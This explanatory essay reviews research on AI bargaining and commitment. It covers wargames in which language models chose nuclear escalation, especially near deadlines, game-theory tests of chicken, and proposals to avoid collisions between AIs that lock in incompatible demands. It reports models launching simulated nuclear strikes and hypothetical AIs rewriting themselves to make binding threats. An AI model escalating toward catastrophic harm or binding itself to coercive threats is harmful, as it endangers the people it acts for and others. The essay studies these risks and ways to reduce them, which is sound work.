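| Both sides did | 20 |
| At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher | 20 |
| At least one side threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | 16 |
| One side launched an all-out nuclear attack | 3 |

The headlines came from the third row, which may slightly overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. Two of the levels above tactical use, targeting the enemy's cities and giving a final warning, are only threats. Payne mentions three cases in which a player made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

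A game also counts if either player reached this level even once. Counting each side of each game separately, 32 of 42 reached it. The one game that stayed below this level was GPT-5.2's long game against itself. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that even the most aggressive model chose this level in at most 11 percent of its actions. The models were still far more ready to use nuclear weapons than any government has been since 1945.

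### Deadlines and the last move

Twelve of the games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2's play changed the most. Without a deadline, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of six cases and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight games and won six of them. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models, but only two of six with a deadline.

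In a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the final turn and reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover". It chose a limited nuclear strike and won. Payne suggests that OpenAI's training on human ratings of the model's answers had made it reluctant to escalate, and that a deadline could overcome this reluctance. He acknowledges that he cannot prove this from outside the company.

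A simpler explanation is that the rules let a player gain territory by escalating on the last turn, when its opponent could no longer respond. Schelling's bargainers are in a similar position just before the midnight bell.

The games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios. In one, Payne told both sides that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that whoever hesitated would face annihilation. In another, defeat meant the overthrow of the government and prison or execution for its leaders. Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. But he reports that GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds of the first-strike scenario, before he enforced the deadline, which suggests that the deadline itself mattered.

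GPT-5.2's earlier restraint misled its opponents. In the game about the government's survival, Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2 was bluffing and expected nothing worse than conventional war. On the same turn, GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes. German leaders made a similar mistake about Russia in July 1914.

### Accidents that could only escalate

The accident rule came closest to Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance that the program would replace it with an action one to three steps higher. This happened on 46 turns in 18 of the games. Only the player whose action had changed knew it was an accident. Payne had prompted the models to consider revealing accidents, but none ever revealed one, and their opponents treated the accidents as deliberate.

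Accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear attacks. In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme, once a final warning and once the campaign of strikes against Gemini. Gemini launched the third attack deliberately.

The LessWrong post objects that the accidents could only make things worse and that Payne's totals mix them with the models' own choices. A one-sided rule is a reasonable way to represent a crisis like the one over Cuba, where the dangerous incidents also pushed toward war, but the objection is fair for comparisons between the models. Payne treats Claude's record of never launching an all-out attack as a self-imposed limit, but it was partly luck. Claude threatened to destroy cities ten times, and that threat is two steps below an all-out attack. If accidents of one, two and three steps were equally likely, each threat had a 3 to 10 percent chance of turning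 into an all-out attack, and the chance of at least one such attack across all ten was 29 to 65 percent.

### How much the setup explains

Payne based the two countries loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960 and gave each leader a personality. President Alpha was cautious, intellectual and worried about looking weak. Premier Beta was unpredictable and dramatic, with a decision style Payne called "intuitive with bravado". Some of what looks like a model's own strategy may come from these profiles. For example, Gemini's output repeated its instructions when it described its "intuitive with bravado" style as a tool it used intentionally.

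Payne anticipated this objection. He replies that every model played both leaders and showed the same tendencies in each role, and that the same profiles produced very different behavior in different models. This is good evidence that the profiles did not cause the differences between the models. But every game used the same two leaders, so it does not show that the models would have been as aggressive without those profiles.

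The scenarios also discouraged yielding. In one, Payne told the leaders that backing down would make three allies reconsider their security ties. A leader who made a concession would also have lost territory under the scoring rules, and the main benefits would have been fewer losses in battle and a lower risk of accidents. These incentives make it less surprising that no model ever made a concession.

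Payne considers 21 games enough to identify the main patterns but too few for statistical confidence in all his findings. The lack of human players is a more serious gap, because nobody knows whether people would have conceded more often under the same rules. The closest comparison is a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, which used older models and a different game. By Payne's account, it found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

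The main expert criticism comes from Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist, and Andrew Reddie, who studies wargaming. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they argue that such games provide data about language models, not about how people behave in a crisis. They are not surprised that the models escalate. The classic works on nuclear strategy, including those of Schelling and Kahn, concentrate on threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to stop a war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, while their private doubts rarely reach the texts that models learn from. Panda and Reddie present this explanation as plausible, not proven.

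Payne partly agrees. He thinks simulations can help researchers study strategy, but only if researchers first establish where the models do and don't reason like people. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defense institute RUSI, similarly suggests that AI could help leaders explore how a crisis might escalate out of control. Games without human players cannot yet show whether the models are good enough for this.

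### Chicken scenarios and promises to swerve

The models in Payne's games often discussed commitment, but their announcements were not binding. The opponent saw an announcement only after both sides had moved, and each player could change course on the next turn. Because no player could commit irrevocably, two players could never become stuck with incompatible demands. The last turn before a deadline came closest to a blind, irrevocable choice.

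*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a game much closer to chicken. GPT-5.1 wrote 1,535 scenarios about risks from AI, each based on one of six standard games, and 379 of them were games of chicken. In each game of chicken, a model advised both sides separately on a single choice between a safe option (swerving) and an aggressive one (going straight).

Across 15 models, both sides chose the safe option in 77 percent of the chicken scenarios, but the rate varied widely between models. It was 27 percent for Qwen3 8B, a small open model, and 40 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast, compared with 95 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and 97 percent for GPT-5.2, both of which had escalated readily in Payne's games.

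The payoffs probably explain much of this contrast. Cobben and colleagues also tested prisoner's dilemmas, in which the aggressive option is better for each side whatever the other does. In those games, GPT-5.2 chose the cooperative option for both sides in 59 percent of scenarios, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in only 18 percent. Payne's scoring rules also rewarded the more aggressive side. The same models seem to be much more careful when joint aggression is clearly the worst outcome, although the two studies differ in many other ways. For example, Payne's games lasted many turns, while each scenario in Cobben and colleagues' study involved a single choice.

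In a further experiment with six models, Cobben and colleagues told each side that the other had signed a binding contract to take the safe option. In the chicken scenarios, this raised the share of crashes from 6 to 38 percent. A message stating only that the other side intended to play safe raised it to 26 percent. Both sides often went straight because each expected the other to swerve.

These crashes happened because each side knew only about the other's contract and treated itself as free to go straight. If both contracts had really been in force, neither side could have gone straight, so the crashes were not collisions between commitments to stand firm. The models seem to have taken a binding contract more seriously than a message. This suggests that they might also yield to an opponent bound to go straight, but Cobben and colleagues did not test that case.

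## Two AI systems that each lock in a demand for 60 percent

The language models in Payne's games could make threats but could not bind themselves. More advanced AI systems may be able to, by altering their own code or building other systems to act for them. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), gives a simple example of how this could go wrong. He wrote the agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between powerful AIs. (A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies.)

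In the example, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a contested resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may therefore lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done so. The demands add up to 120 percent, and neither successor can lower its own.

Schelling's bargainers, whose letters crossed in the mail, had the same problem. The resource could be almost anything AIs might dispute. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) mentions shares of computing power, legal settlements, and the values of a successor that two AIs train together.

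### How software might bind itself

An AI could hand its side of the negotiation to another program with fixed instructions, let the other side audit those instructions, and take no further part. The program would be in a similar position to Schelling's buyer's agent, whose board cannot meet again for months.

Programs could also read each other's code. In research on *program equilibrium*, each player submits a program that chooses a move after reading the other player's program. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate. If one of them submitted a different program instead, the other player's program would defect, so neither gains by switching.

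Reading each other's code solves the prisoner's dilemma because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. It helps less when they have to divide something, because if one prefers a 60-40 split and the other prefers 40-60, reading the code does not settle which split to choose.

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. It can hold a deposit and pay it out only under conditions fixed in advance. An AI could use one to make a bet like that of Schelling's house buyer. The contract could even destroy a forfeited deposit, leaving no third party to buy off. But the contract only creates a revoking cost, and it can act only on facts entered into the record. A blockchain also records contracts at intervals, about every 12 seconds on Ethereum, so two parties can bind themselves in the same interval before either can confirm what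 the other has done.

Smart contracts and programs that read each other's code already exist, but binding an advanced AI is much harder. DiGiovanni suggests that AIs might one day retrain themselves to hold new goals, and that *interpretability* tools, which researchers use to study a model's inner workings, might let others verify the change. At present, an auditor cannot reliably tell from a model's billions of learned numbers what it would demand in a situation it has never faced. As with an automated nuclear threat, publishing the instructions does not prove that the system will follow them. An AI that has visibly committed itself might also have another program ready to reverse the commitment at the last moment.

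These weaknesses would make commitments less reliable, but not necessarily make collisions rarer. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, a small chance that a commitment would fail led both sides to claim everything. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) both warn that better ways to commit can support threats as well as cooperation.

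### How often commitments would cross

A simple calculation illustrates how the danger depends on speed, though it is not an estimate for real systems. Suppose each AI picks a random moment within a period of length T to lock in its demand for 60 percent, and each sees the other's commitment after a lag of d. An AI that sees the other's commitment before making its own accepts the remaining 40 percent. The demands therefore collide only if the two AIs commit within d of each other.

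To find the probability, draw a square whose sides are the two AIs' possible moments. The moments are at least d apart in two corner triangles, which together have an area of (T − d)². The chance that both commit blind is the rest of the square as a share of the whole:

1 − (1 − d/T)²

| Lag as a share of the period | Chance that both commit blind |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 25% | 44% |
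| 50% | 75% |
| 100% | 100% |

The risk of a collision depends only on the ratio of d to T. If both AIs decide and verify a thousand times faster than people, the risk is the same as for people. Collisions become rarer if only verification speeds up, and more common if only commitment does. The two may not speed up equally, because an AI may be able to change a successor's instructions in seconds while the other side needs days to audit them.

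Each AI also has a reason to commit early. Suppose the lag is a tenth of the period, a collision leaves both sides with nothing, and the other AI still picks its moment at random. An AI that commits at the start gets 60 percent of the resource unless the other commits within the lag, so it averages 54 percent. An AI that never commits and takes what the other leaves gets 40 percent, and an AI that waits until the last possible moment to commit averages 36 percent.

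If both AIs respond by moving earlier, the period T shrinks while the lag d stays the same. With a lag of one hour, cutting the period from ten hours to two raises the chance of a collision from 19 to 75 percent.

The risk of a collision limits this rush. If the period is less than three times the lag, an AI that commits at the start averages less than the 40 percent it could get by waiting. If each side also loses the value of the whole resource in a collision, waiting is better when the period is less than eight times the lag. But an AI can apply these limits only if it knows roughly when the other is likely to commit, and it may guess wrong.

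### The pressure to commit before thinking

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo made an influential argument in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) that this pressure could be severe. He considers agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. He calls them both bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone likely to give in without retaliating, and give in to credible threats themselves unless they have a reputation to protect. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do.

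In Kokotajlo's sense, an agent commits "first" if it has not yet learned of the other's commitment, even if the other committed earlier in time. A capable AI might learn of the other AI's commitment just by reasoning about that AI or simulating it. Thinking longer can then be a disadvantage, because the AI may discover a commitment it would rather not have known about. The agents would benefit as a group from learning more before they commit, but each gains by committing sooner, when it knows less.

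In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. They define bullying slightly differently. One thinks it means demanding more than Nash's bargaining solution allows. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. Many years later the AIs meet, and their commitments lock them into all-out war.

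The two solutions agree when the parties' situations are symmetrical, but they can differ considerably when they are not. Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units of computing power. A can use all 100, but B can use at most 50. Nash's solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives each of them 50 units. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each two thirds of its maximum, which is about 67 units for A and 33 for B. If A has committed to Kalai-Smorodinsky and B to Nash, they demand 117 units between them, even though neither is trying to exploit the other and each can defend its principle.

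Kokotajlo considered the objection that threats and destructive fights are fairly rare among people today. He replied that an AI could make a drastic commitment just by altering its code, and could prove that commitment more easily than a person can. Some AIs might be hard to retaliate against, or might care little about their reputation because they do not expect to meet others as powerful as they are. He added that people do fight even when it harms them greatly, especially where no authority can stop them.

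These replies show why human experience may be a poor guide, but not how often AIs would collide. The argument applies best to agents that care only about consequences. Kokotajlo was not certain that the problem would be a big one. He later pointed out that making demands is worthwhile only if most opponents are likely to yield. If many have evolved or learned to resist exploitation, an aggressive commitment mostly leads to fights.

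### Why an AI might refuse to look

In *Taboo "equilibrium"* (2026), DiGiovanni examines three ways two AIs might try to avoid incompatible demands by reading each other's commitments and making their own depend on what they find. He imagines two AI bargainers, Alice and Bob, who can make fully credible commitments and have no private information. Each commits to a program that will do the bargaining.

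Bob could look at Alice's program before choosing his own, perhaps on a server they both trust, and then choose a compatible demand. But Alice can write her program to demand more if Bob has looked. She may reason that someone who looks probably intends to adapt to what he sees, so a higher demand is likely to succeed. If her program cannot check whether he looked, she can watch the server and lock in a high demand as soon as he looks.

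Suppose Bob expects Alice to demand 80 percent if he looks, which would leave him 20 percent. If he demands half without looking, he thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the demands will be compatible and a 30 percent chance of a conflict that leaves him with nothing. Not looking then gives him 35 percent on average, so he doesn't look. He would look only if a conflict, besides leaving him with nothing, also caused him a further loss greater than half the value of the resource.

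Alice may also avoid information about Bob. Suppose she wants to use a sophisticated bargaining program but cannot yet prove that she is committed to it. Meanwhile, Bob might commit to a high demand, hoping that she will see it and adapt. DiGiovanni explains that she might block her own means of learning about his demand, to show him that he cannot influence her. Schelling's unreachable bargainer had a similar advantage. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky because Bob might do the same.

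Instead of looking first, Bob could choose a program that demands 60 percent but accepts less if Alice's demand is incompatible. But Alice can write her program to demand more from any program that yields in this way. DiGiovanni notes in a footnote to the 60 percent example that an AI may keep its demand unconditional because others might exploit a willingness to back down.

Suppose that both programs demand 60 percent and that neither will go below 40. Alice and Bob then face the same payoffs as the union and the employer in Crawford's model. Being able to make conditional commitments doesn't end the game of chicken, because Alice and Bob now play it earlier, when each decides whether to write a program that yields.

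Finally, Alice and Bob might rely on thinking alike. If two copies of the same program face the same decision, each can infer that the other will make the same choice. A copy that demands 60 percent should therefore expect a collision, and one that demands half should expect a deal. Under some decision theories, an agent should treat its choice as determining what similar agents choose, even if they cannot communicate.

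DiGiovanni replies that following the same decision theory does not make two agents this similar. They may have different information, model the situation differently, notice different evidence about each other, or use different shortcuts when an exact calculation is too hard. In a 2023 post, he added that bargaining methods develop in response to particular opponents. Two capable AIs that learned from different opponents could therefore end up bargaining differently.

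DiGiovanni claims only that none of the three methods guarantees compatible demands, not that collisions are inevitable. How often these methods fail depends on what AIs believe about each other, and he doubts that their beliefs will be accurate enough to produce an equilibrium. Alice might study Bob's earlier negotiations, but the stakes were probably lower, and Bob has changed his mind about his opponents since then. The students in Jena had 16 rounds to learn what others would demand, but two AIs in a single important negotiation might have no comparable experience.

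His model also leaves out factors that could help. It includes only two agents, so neither has to protect its reputation, but an AI that will have to deal with many others later might hold back. It also leaves out the choices of developers, who could train an AI to ask for equal shares. Finally, the model assumes that commitments are fully credible, which makes committing more attractive, since AIs that cannot prove what they have done have less to gain from binding themselves.

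### Demanding only a fair share

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the argument in the comments on Kokotajlo's post. He wrote that commitment races occur only between agents that in some sense "act like idiots" when they meet an opponent who seems committed. In his view, a sensible agent would respond in a way that makes an unfair demand unprofitable, so there would be no reason to race.

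Yudkowsky used the ultimatum game as an example. Suppose someone demands $6 out of $10 and will otherwise leave both players with nothing. Yudkowsky thinks $5 is fair, so he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then gets, on average, slightly less than the $5 a fair demand would have brought. Committing to the demand earlier does not help, because his chance of accepting depends only on the size of the demand.

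More generally, if the agent thinks the opponent's fair share is f and the opponent demands x, the agent accepts with a probability just below f/x. When the fair share is 50 percent, it refuses a demand for 51 percent about one time in fifty and a demand for 80 percent more than a third of the time. The policy makes small disagreements much less dangerous. In the dispute over computing power, B thinks A should get 50 units and A demands 67. Under Yudkowsky's policy, B would refuse about a quarter of the time, whereas two rigid commitments would collide every time.

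When Yudkowsky refuses, he loses the $4 he could have had, so under this policy he averages about $3.33 against a demand for $6. The loss is worthwhile if it deters people from making such demands, but it cannot deter someone who has already committed to one without considering how Yudkowsky would respond.

DiGiovanni made this objection in his 2023 post, arguing that fair demands solve the problem only if nearly all capable agents make them, or if other agents choose their demands in response to the fair agent's policy. The second condition is doubtful because the fair agent does not adjust its policy to theirs. An opponent can reason the same way, make an unconditional demand for more than half, and expect most agents to comply.

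Another commenter suggested that a rival could check what Yudkowsky considers fair and punish him according to how far that is from the rival's own standard. Yudkowsky would then have a reason to adopt the rival's standard, just as his policy gives the rival a reason to adopt his. He replied that sufficiently smart agents would refuse to reward attempts to outmaneuver them in this way. Refusing may be the right response, but both still lose if the rival is already committed.

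Wei Dai, a researcher who had thought about the problem on and off since 2009, wrote that he did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's example into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic problem he could not resolve. He said he had been describing properties a solution should have, but had no way to derive one from first principles.

Fair demands can be a good policy despite the objections. DiGiovanni expects them to be more common than aggressive ones because a wider range of agents will accept them. Most people in the laboratory also settled on equal division. The policy works less well when the agents disagree about what is fair, or when one of them cares little about the losses from a fight.

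### Acting on a policy chosen in advance

Some decision theorists think that a sensible agent does not need to rush into commitments. Under an *updateless* decision theory, an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning about its situation. Suppose someone threatens such an agent. Giving in might now be better for the agent, but a policy of refusing would have deterred the threat, so it refuses. It gets the benefit of an early commitment without having to make one when it knew less.

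In his 2023 post, DiGiovanni accepted that such a theory could prevent some foolish commitments, if the agent can actually follow it and convince others that it does. An agent that had bound itself to one idea of fairness without having thought of another could ask what a wiser version of itself would have chosen. But he did not think the theory would end the conflict between two agents that understand the situation well. Each has a reason to ignore what it learns about the other's demand, because an agent that adapts to such information is easier to exploit. If both ignore it, they are playing chicken as if neither could see the other's demand.

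In the earlier game with demands of 60 or 40, asking for 60 is worthwhile if the other side is less than one third likely to do the same. Before they learn anything about each other, one agent puts that probability at 20 percent and the other at 25. The first therefore expects an average of 48 percent from demanding 60, and the second expects 45. Both figures are higher than the safe 40, so both agents demand 60 and collide. Each took a risk that seemed reasonable, but both had underestimated the chance that the other would demand 60.

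Kokotajlo considers adopting an updateless theory part of the race to commit, because it amounts to making many commitments at once. The policy an agent adopts depends on its beliefs at the time, and the advantage of moving early gives it a reason to choose a policy before those beliefs are very good. DiGiovanni also counts a decision to follow an updateless theory as a commitment.

### Is there any hurry?

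A more optimistic reply from 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argues that superintelligent AIs (ASIs) would have no reason to rush. It mainly concerns AIs so far apart that they can learn about each other only through simulation. Such an AI could think for as long as it liked, commit, and only then simulate the others to see what they had chosen. It would have to finish before it had done too much computing for the others to simulate, but that deadline would be very distant.

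This is a good answer to the claim that such AIs must commit before they have thought properly. It applies less well to AIs negotiating in the same world, where one may win by proving its commitment first. Even when there is no hurry, each side commits without knowing what the other has committed to, so they need a way to keep a small mismatch from becoming a disaster.

The post proposes graded punishment. Suppose two AIs each claim 51 percent of a pie. Each commits to destroy whatever the other takes above 49 percent, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. At first each gets 50 percent. Each then destroys one point of the other's share, which leaves both two points short of their claims and sets off a smaller round of destruction. The process ends with both at 47 percent, so together they lose 6 percent of the pie rather than all of it.

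Losses grow quickly as the claims increase. If each side claims c percent under the same rule, each gets 200 − 3c percent. Two claims of 60 percent would leave each side with 20 percent, so the AIs would destroy 60 percent of the resource. Two claims of about 67 percent would leave nothing. The rule helps most when the parties already nearly agree. According to the post, superintelligent AIs should be able to predict each other well enough to get close to agreement.

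The post's author became less confident within days of publication. On April 13, 2025, the author gave the solution a 75 percent chance of working, out of concern that an AI might unintentionally imagine another AI accurately enough to become vulnerable to its threats. Three days later, the author added that the argument had a potentially fatal flaw and that commitment races might remain a serious problem.

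The flaw concerns opponents that never adapt to anyone, like "a rock with an ultimatum". An AI might add an exception to its commitment and yield to opponents that became rigid before they could know about the exception. This would avoid a fight with them without encouraging anyone else to become rigid. But if many AIs reason this way, rigidity benefits those that adopt it without knowing that it will, and the race may begin again. The post now defends graded punishment only as a way to contain small clashes between agents that end up in such a race.

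### Capable agents and early mistakes

DiGiovanni wrote in 2023 that he expected smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he objected to how confidently others ruled it out. In the same discussion with Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo agreed that agents that deserve to be called rational would probably handle commitment races safely, but he was not confident that the first powerful AIs would be that rational.

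Both are therefore concerned about AIs that can bind themselves before they have learned to bargain well. Skill at other tasks may not carry over, because an opponent in a negotiation, unlike a mathematics problem, may react to what the AI does. People could also commit an AI too early, by giving it a rigid demand or training it never to accept less than some share. A much wiser successor might then be unable to undo the commitment.

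DiGiovanni plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without first considering safer alternatives. In the agenda, he reports from informal experience that early 2026 models were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when he and his colleagues gave them substantial background material. This is weak evidence about how later systems will bargain, but it suggests that an AI can become very capable in other ways before it reasons well about these improvements.

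## Proposals to limit the damage when demands turn out incompatible

AI bargainers may commit to demands without learning each other's, because each fears it would be easier to exploit if it knew the other's demand. Several proposals accept that the demands may therefore be incompatible and try to reduce the damage when they are. Most of these proposals would arrange a way out in advance, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev had to preserve theirs as the Cuban missile crisis unfolded in 1962.

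The main objection to these proposals is that parties may demand more if a clash would hurt them less. In the mixed-strategy equilibrium of chicken, making the crash milder makes it so much more likely that both drivers end up worse off. A proposal therefore has to reduce the damage without encouraging the parties to demand more.

### Safe Pareto improvements

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced safe Pareto improvements, which leave nobody worse off no matter how the bargaining would otherwise have gone.

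In their main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a commission to decide what to do. A commission can demand the desert or refrain, and it can raise an army or not. Raising an army is better whatever the other side does, so both commissions will raise one. That leaves these payoffs, with country A's listed first:

| | B demands | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| A demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
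| A refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The two parliaments could instead agree to forbid their commissions from raising armies and to have them treat a clash of demands as worth −3 to each country, although without armies it is really worth 1. The commissions then face the same table as before and should make the same choices, but a clash that would have led to war now leads to a harmless dispute. In the random equilibrium, where each commission demands the desert one time in four, the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

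In symbols, let Γ be the original game, Γˢ the game under the new instructions, Π(Γ) the outcome the commissions would reach in Γ, and u the countries' true payoffs. Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if

u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ))

holds for both countries with certainty. The parliaments don't need to know Π, which describes how the commissions play. They need only assume that the commissions avoid options that are always worse and play games with the same structure in the same way. DiGiovanni uses a more general definition, in which a change f to the parties' bargaining programs p is a safe Pareto improvement if every party does at least as well under f(p) as under p, for every p in some range.

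Each instruction must apply only if the other country gives the matching one. Otherwise, a country that kept its army could invade its unarmed neighbor. Both parliaments must also issue the instructions before the commissions choose, and be able to verify that the commissions will follow them. Verification is the hardest requirement, because a commission that secretly regards the clash as harmless will be too willing to risk it. An AI whose goals others could inspect might meet it more easily than a committee of people.

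### A fallback in both programs

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies bargainers that submit programs able to read each other's code. A *renegotiation program* makes the same demand as a bargainer's original program but adds a fallback in case the demands are incompatible.

In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, two AIs are negotiating over the values of a successor. A's original program demands 50 percent of the influence over those values, whatever happens. B's demands 80 percent and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. Suppose the device would cost each side 100, while an ordinary struggle for control would be worth 10 to each on average. If both AIs submit renegotiation programs, these take the following steps:

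1. Each program checks whether the other is also a renegotiation program. If it is not, the first program follows its original instructions.
2. Each works out what the two original programs would have done. The demands add up to 130 percent, so B would have triggered the device.
3. Each proposes an outcome it would accept instead. Both propose a struggle for control without doomsday devices.
4. The proposals match, so both programs carry them out. Each side gets 10 instead of −100.

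The demands stay at 50 and 80 percent throughout. If only one AI adds the fallback, the result is still −100 for both, so an AI loses nothing by adding it unless the other side punishes it for doing so. Both programs have to be in place before the bargaining starts, and each AI must be able to read the other's program and trust that it really controls what the other AI does.

The fallback fails if the proposals don't match. A might propose an equal split while B proposes that A accept 20 percent. Both proposals are better for both parties than the device, but the parties now disagree over the fallback as they did over the original demands. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the *SPI selection problem*, where SPI stands for safe Pareto improvement.

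DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Each party's program specifies a set of acceptable fallbacks, which may depend on the other program, and the two programs select an outcome from the overlap between their sets. Under certain assumptions about the parties' beliefs, neither party loses by making its set large enough to guarantee both sides a minimum. That minimum is the least a party could get in any *efficient* deal, meaning one where no party could do better without another doing worse.

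Suppose two assistants are scheduling a meeting and have three possible slots. The first is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second reverses those values, and the third is worth 1 to each. Each side is then guaranteed at least 1, rather than the 0 it would get without a meeting. But when the parties are dividing a fixed amount, one efficient deal gives everything to the other side, so the guaranteed minimum is only what a party would get by conceding completely. That guarantee would rule out the doomsday device, but the parties could still waste the whole resource. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no higher minimum can be guaranteed.

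A fallback can also simulate the conflict it replaces. For example, two parties about to go to war over territory might instead hold a lottery in which each side's chance of winning equals its chance of winning the war. They would have to agree on those chances, but each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength. DiGiovanni cites single combat as a historical precedent but warns that such cases differ in important ways.

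### Redirecting threats

A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that someone gives an AI agent so that threats will target that goal instead of something the person really values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a blog post in 2017.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can tell his agent to care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about stopping the advertisements. She can then threaten to burn the money instead.

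Suppose the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000, and his agent refuses 40 percent of such demands. If Alice always carries out her threat after a refusal, the expected damage to Bob falls from $400 to zero. His agent still gives in to Alice 60 percent of the time, and she loses $100 otherwise. Bob doesn't have to judge whether she would really have made the threat, which he would have to do if he were paying her to leave him alone.

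At this point Alice has no reason to prefer one threat to the other. To give her a reason to choose the threat to burn money, DiGiovanni suggests that the agent respond to it as it would to an ordinary threat that is slightly worse for her to carry out. She could then get the same response while risking a smaller loss if she has to follow through. If she is not quite sure that the agent cares about burned money, the difference may need to be larger.

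Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and tested whether a model gave in to both at the same rate. Simply explaining the goal to the model worked much worse than two other methods:

- **Extra training.** The model learns from examples to answer a threat to burn money as it would answer the ordinary one.
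- **Three separate steps.** The model first detects a threat to burn money and then rewrites it as the matching ordinary threat. Finally, it answers the rewritten version without seeing the original.

The two methods matched the responses about equally well, but the three-step method changed the model's behavior in other situations the least. The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced. Before the researchers instructed them not to, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones.

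These results concern only the agent's side of the exchange. Alice must also believe that the agent cares about burned money, or she will threaten Bob with the advertisements instead. The agent has a reason to care less than it claims, since the new threat does not harm Bob.

An agent may also have to adopt the surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitment. If it already cares about burned money, it has something to lose when it decides how much to demand. If Bob instead sets his demands first, knowing that threats will later target something harmless, he can demand recklessly. Developers could also accidentally prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a rule that an AI may never change its values without human approval, which would stop the AI from adopting the goal if it couldn't reach a human.

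### Successively worse counter-offers

Yudkowsky suggested that parties who disagree about fairness could each prepare a list of offers. Each list starts with the deal that party considers fair. Every later offer is worse for both sides, but the party making it gives up more than the other does. The parties settle on a deal that appears on both lists.

Suppose A thinks $100 should be split equally, while B thinks B should get $60. Each lists a series of offers, starting with the split they think is right. Each step down a list reduces the share of the party making the offer by $2 and the other party's share by $1. After ten steps, both lists reach $30 for A and $40 for B. The two lose $30 between them, but they would have lost all $100 if both had made rigid demands. B gains nothing by asking for more than half, because an equal split would have given B $50.

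Milder penalties waste less but deter less. If each party gives up $10 for every dollar it takes from the other, they settle at about $39 and $49, so B loses only about a dollar by claiming $60 instead of $50. Harsh penalties can fail altogether when the demands are far apart. For example, with demands of $50 and $80 and the original steps, A would have nothing left before the lists met.

Both parties need to adopt the procedure before they fix their demands, and each must trust the other to follow its list. A party that expects its opponent to back down anyway may refuse to take part, fearing that the opponent will open with a higher demand once it is safe from the worst kind of conflict. To reassure the party, the opponent would have to prove that it would have made the same demand if the party had refused, which is harder than proving what it will do now.

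### Time to take a commitment back

The Boomerang proposal would give the parties a chance to cancel their commitments. Each party would publish its commitment on a shared system that records the time, such as a blockchain or a register run by an international body. The commitment would become binding only after a fixed delay, and before then the party would submit a sealed decision to keep or cancel it. Only the party whose commitment becomes binding later could make its decision depend on the other's.

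Suppose Alice throws out her steering wheel one second into a race, and Bob throws out his a second later without having seen her do it. If commitments become binding only after a one-minute delay, each has time to learn what the other has done. Bob can then submit a decision to cancel his commitment unless Alice cancels hers. If Alice keeps her commitment, Bob swerves. The delay has to be longer than the observation lag and end before the cars meet.

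The rules don't force Bob to be sensible. In the proposal's example, each driver's payoff is -100 for a crash, -20 for swerving, and 10 for making the other swerve. Alice expects to do better by keeping her commitment only if she thinks Bob is less than about 27 percent likely to keep his regardless. A driver with a reputation for ruthlessness might therefore win even after committing second, and two such drivers would still crash.

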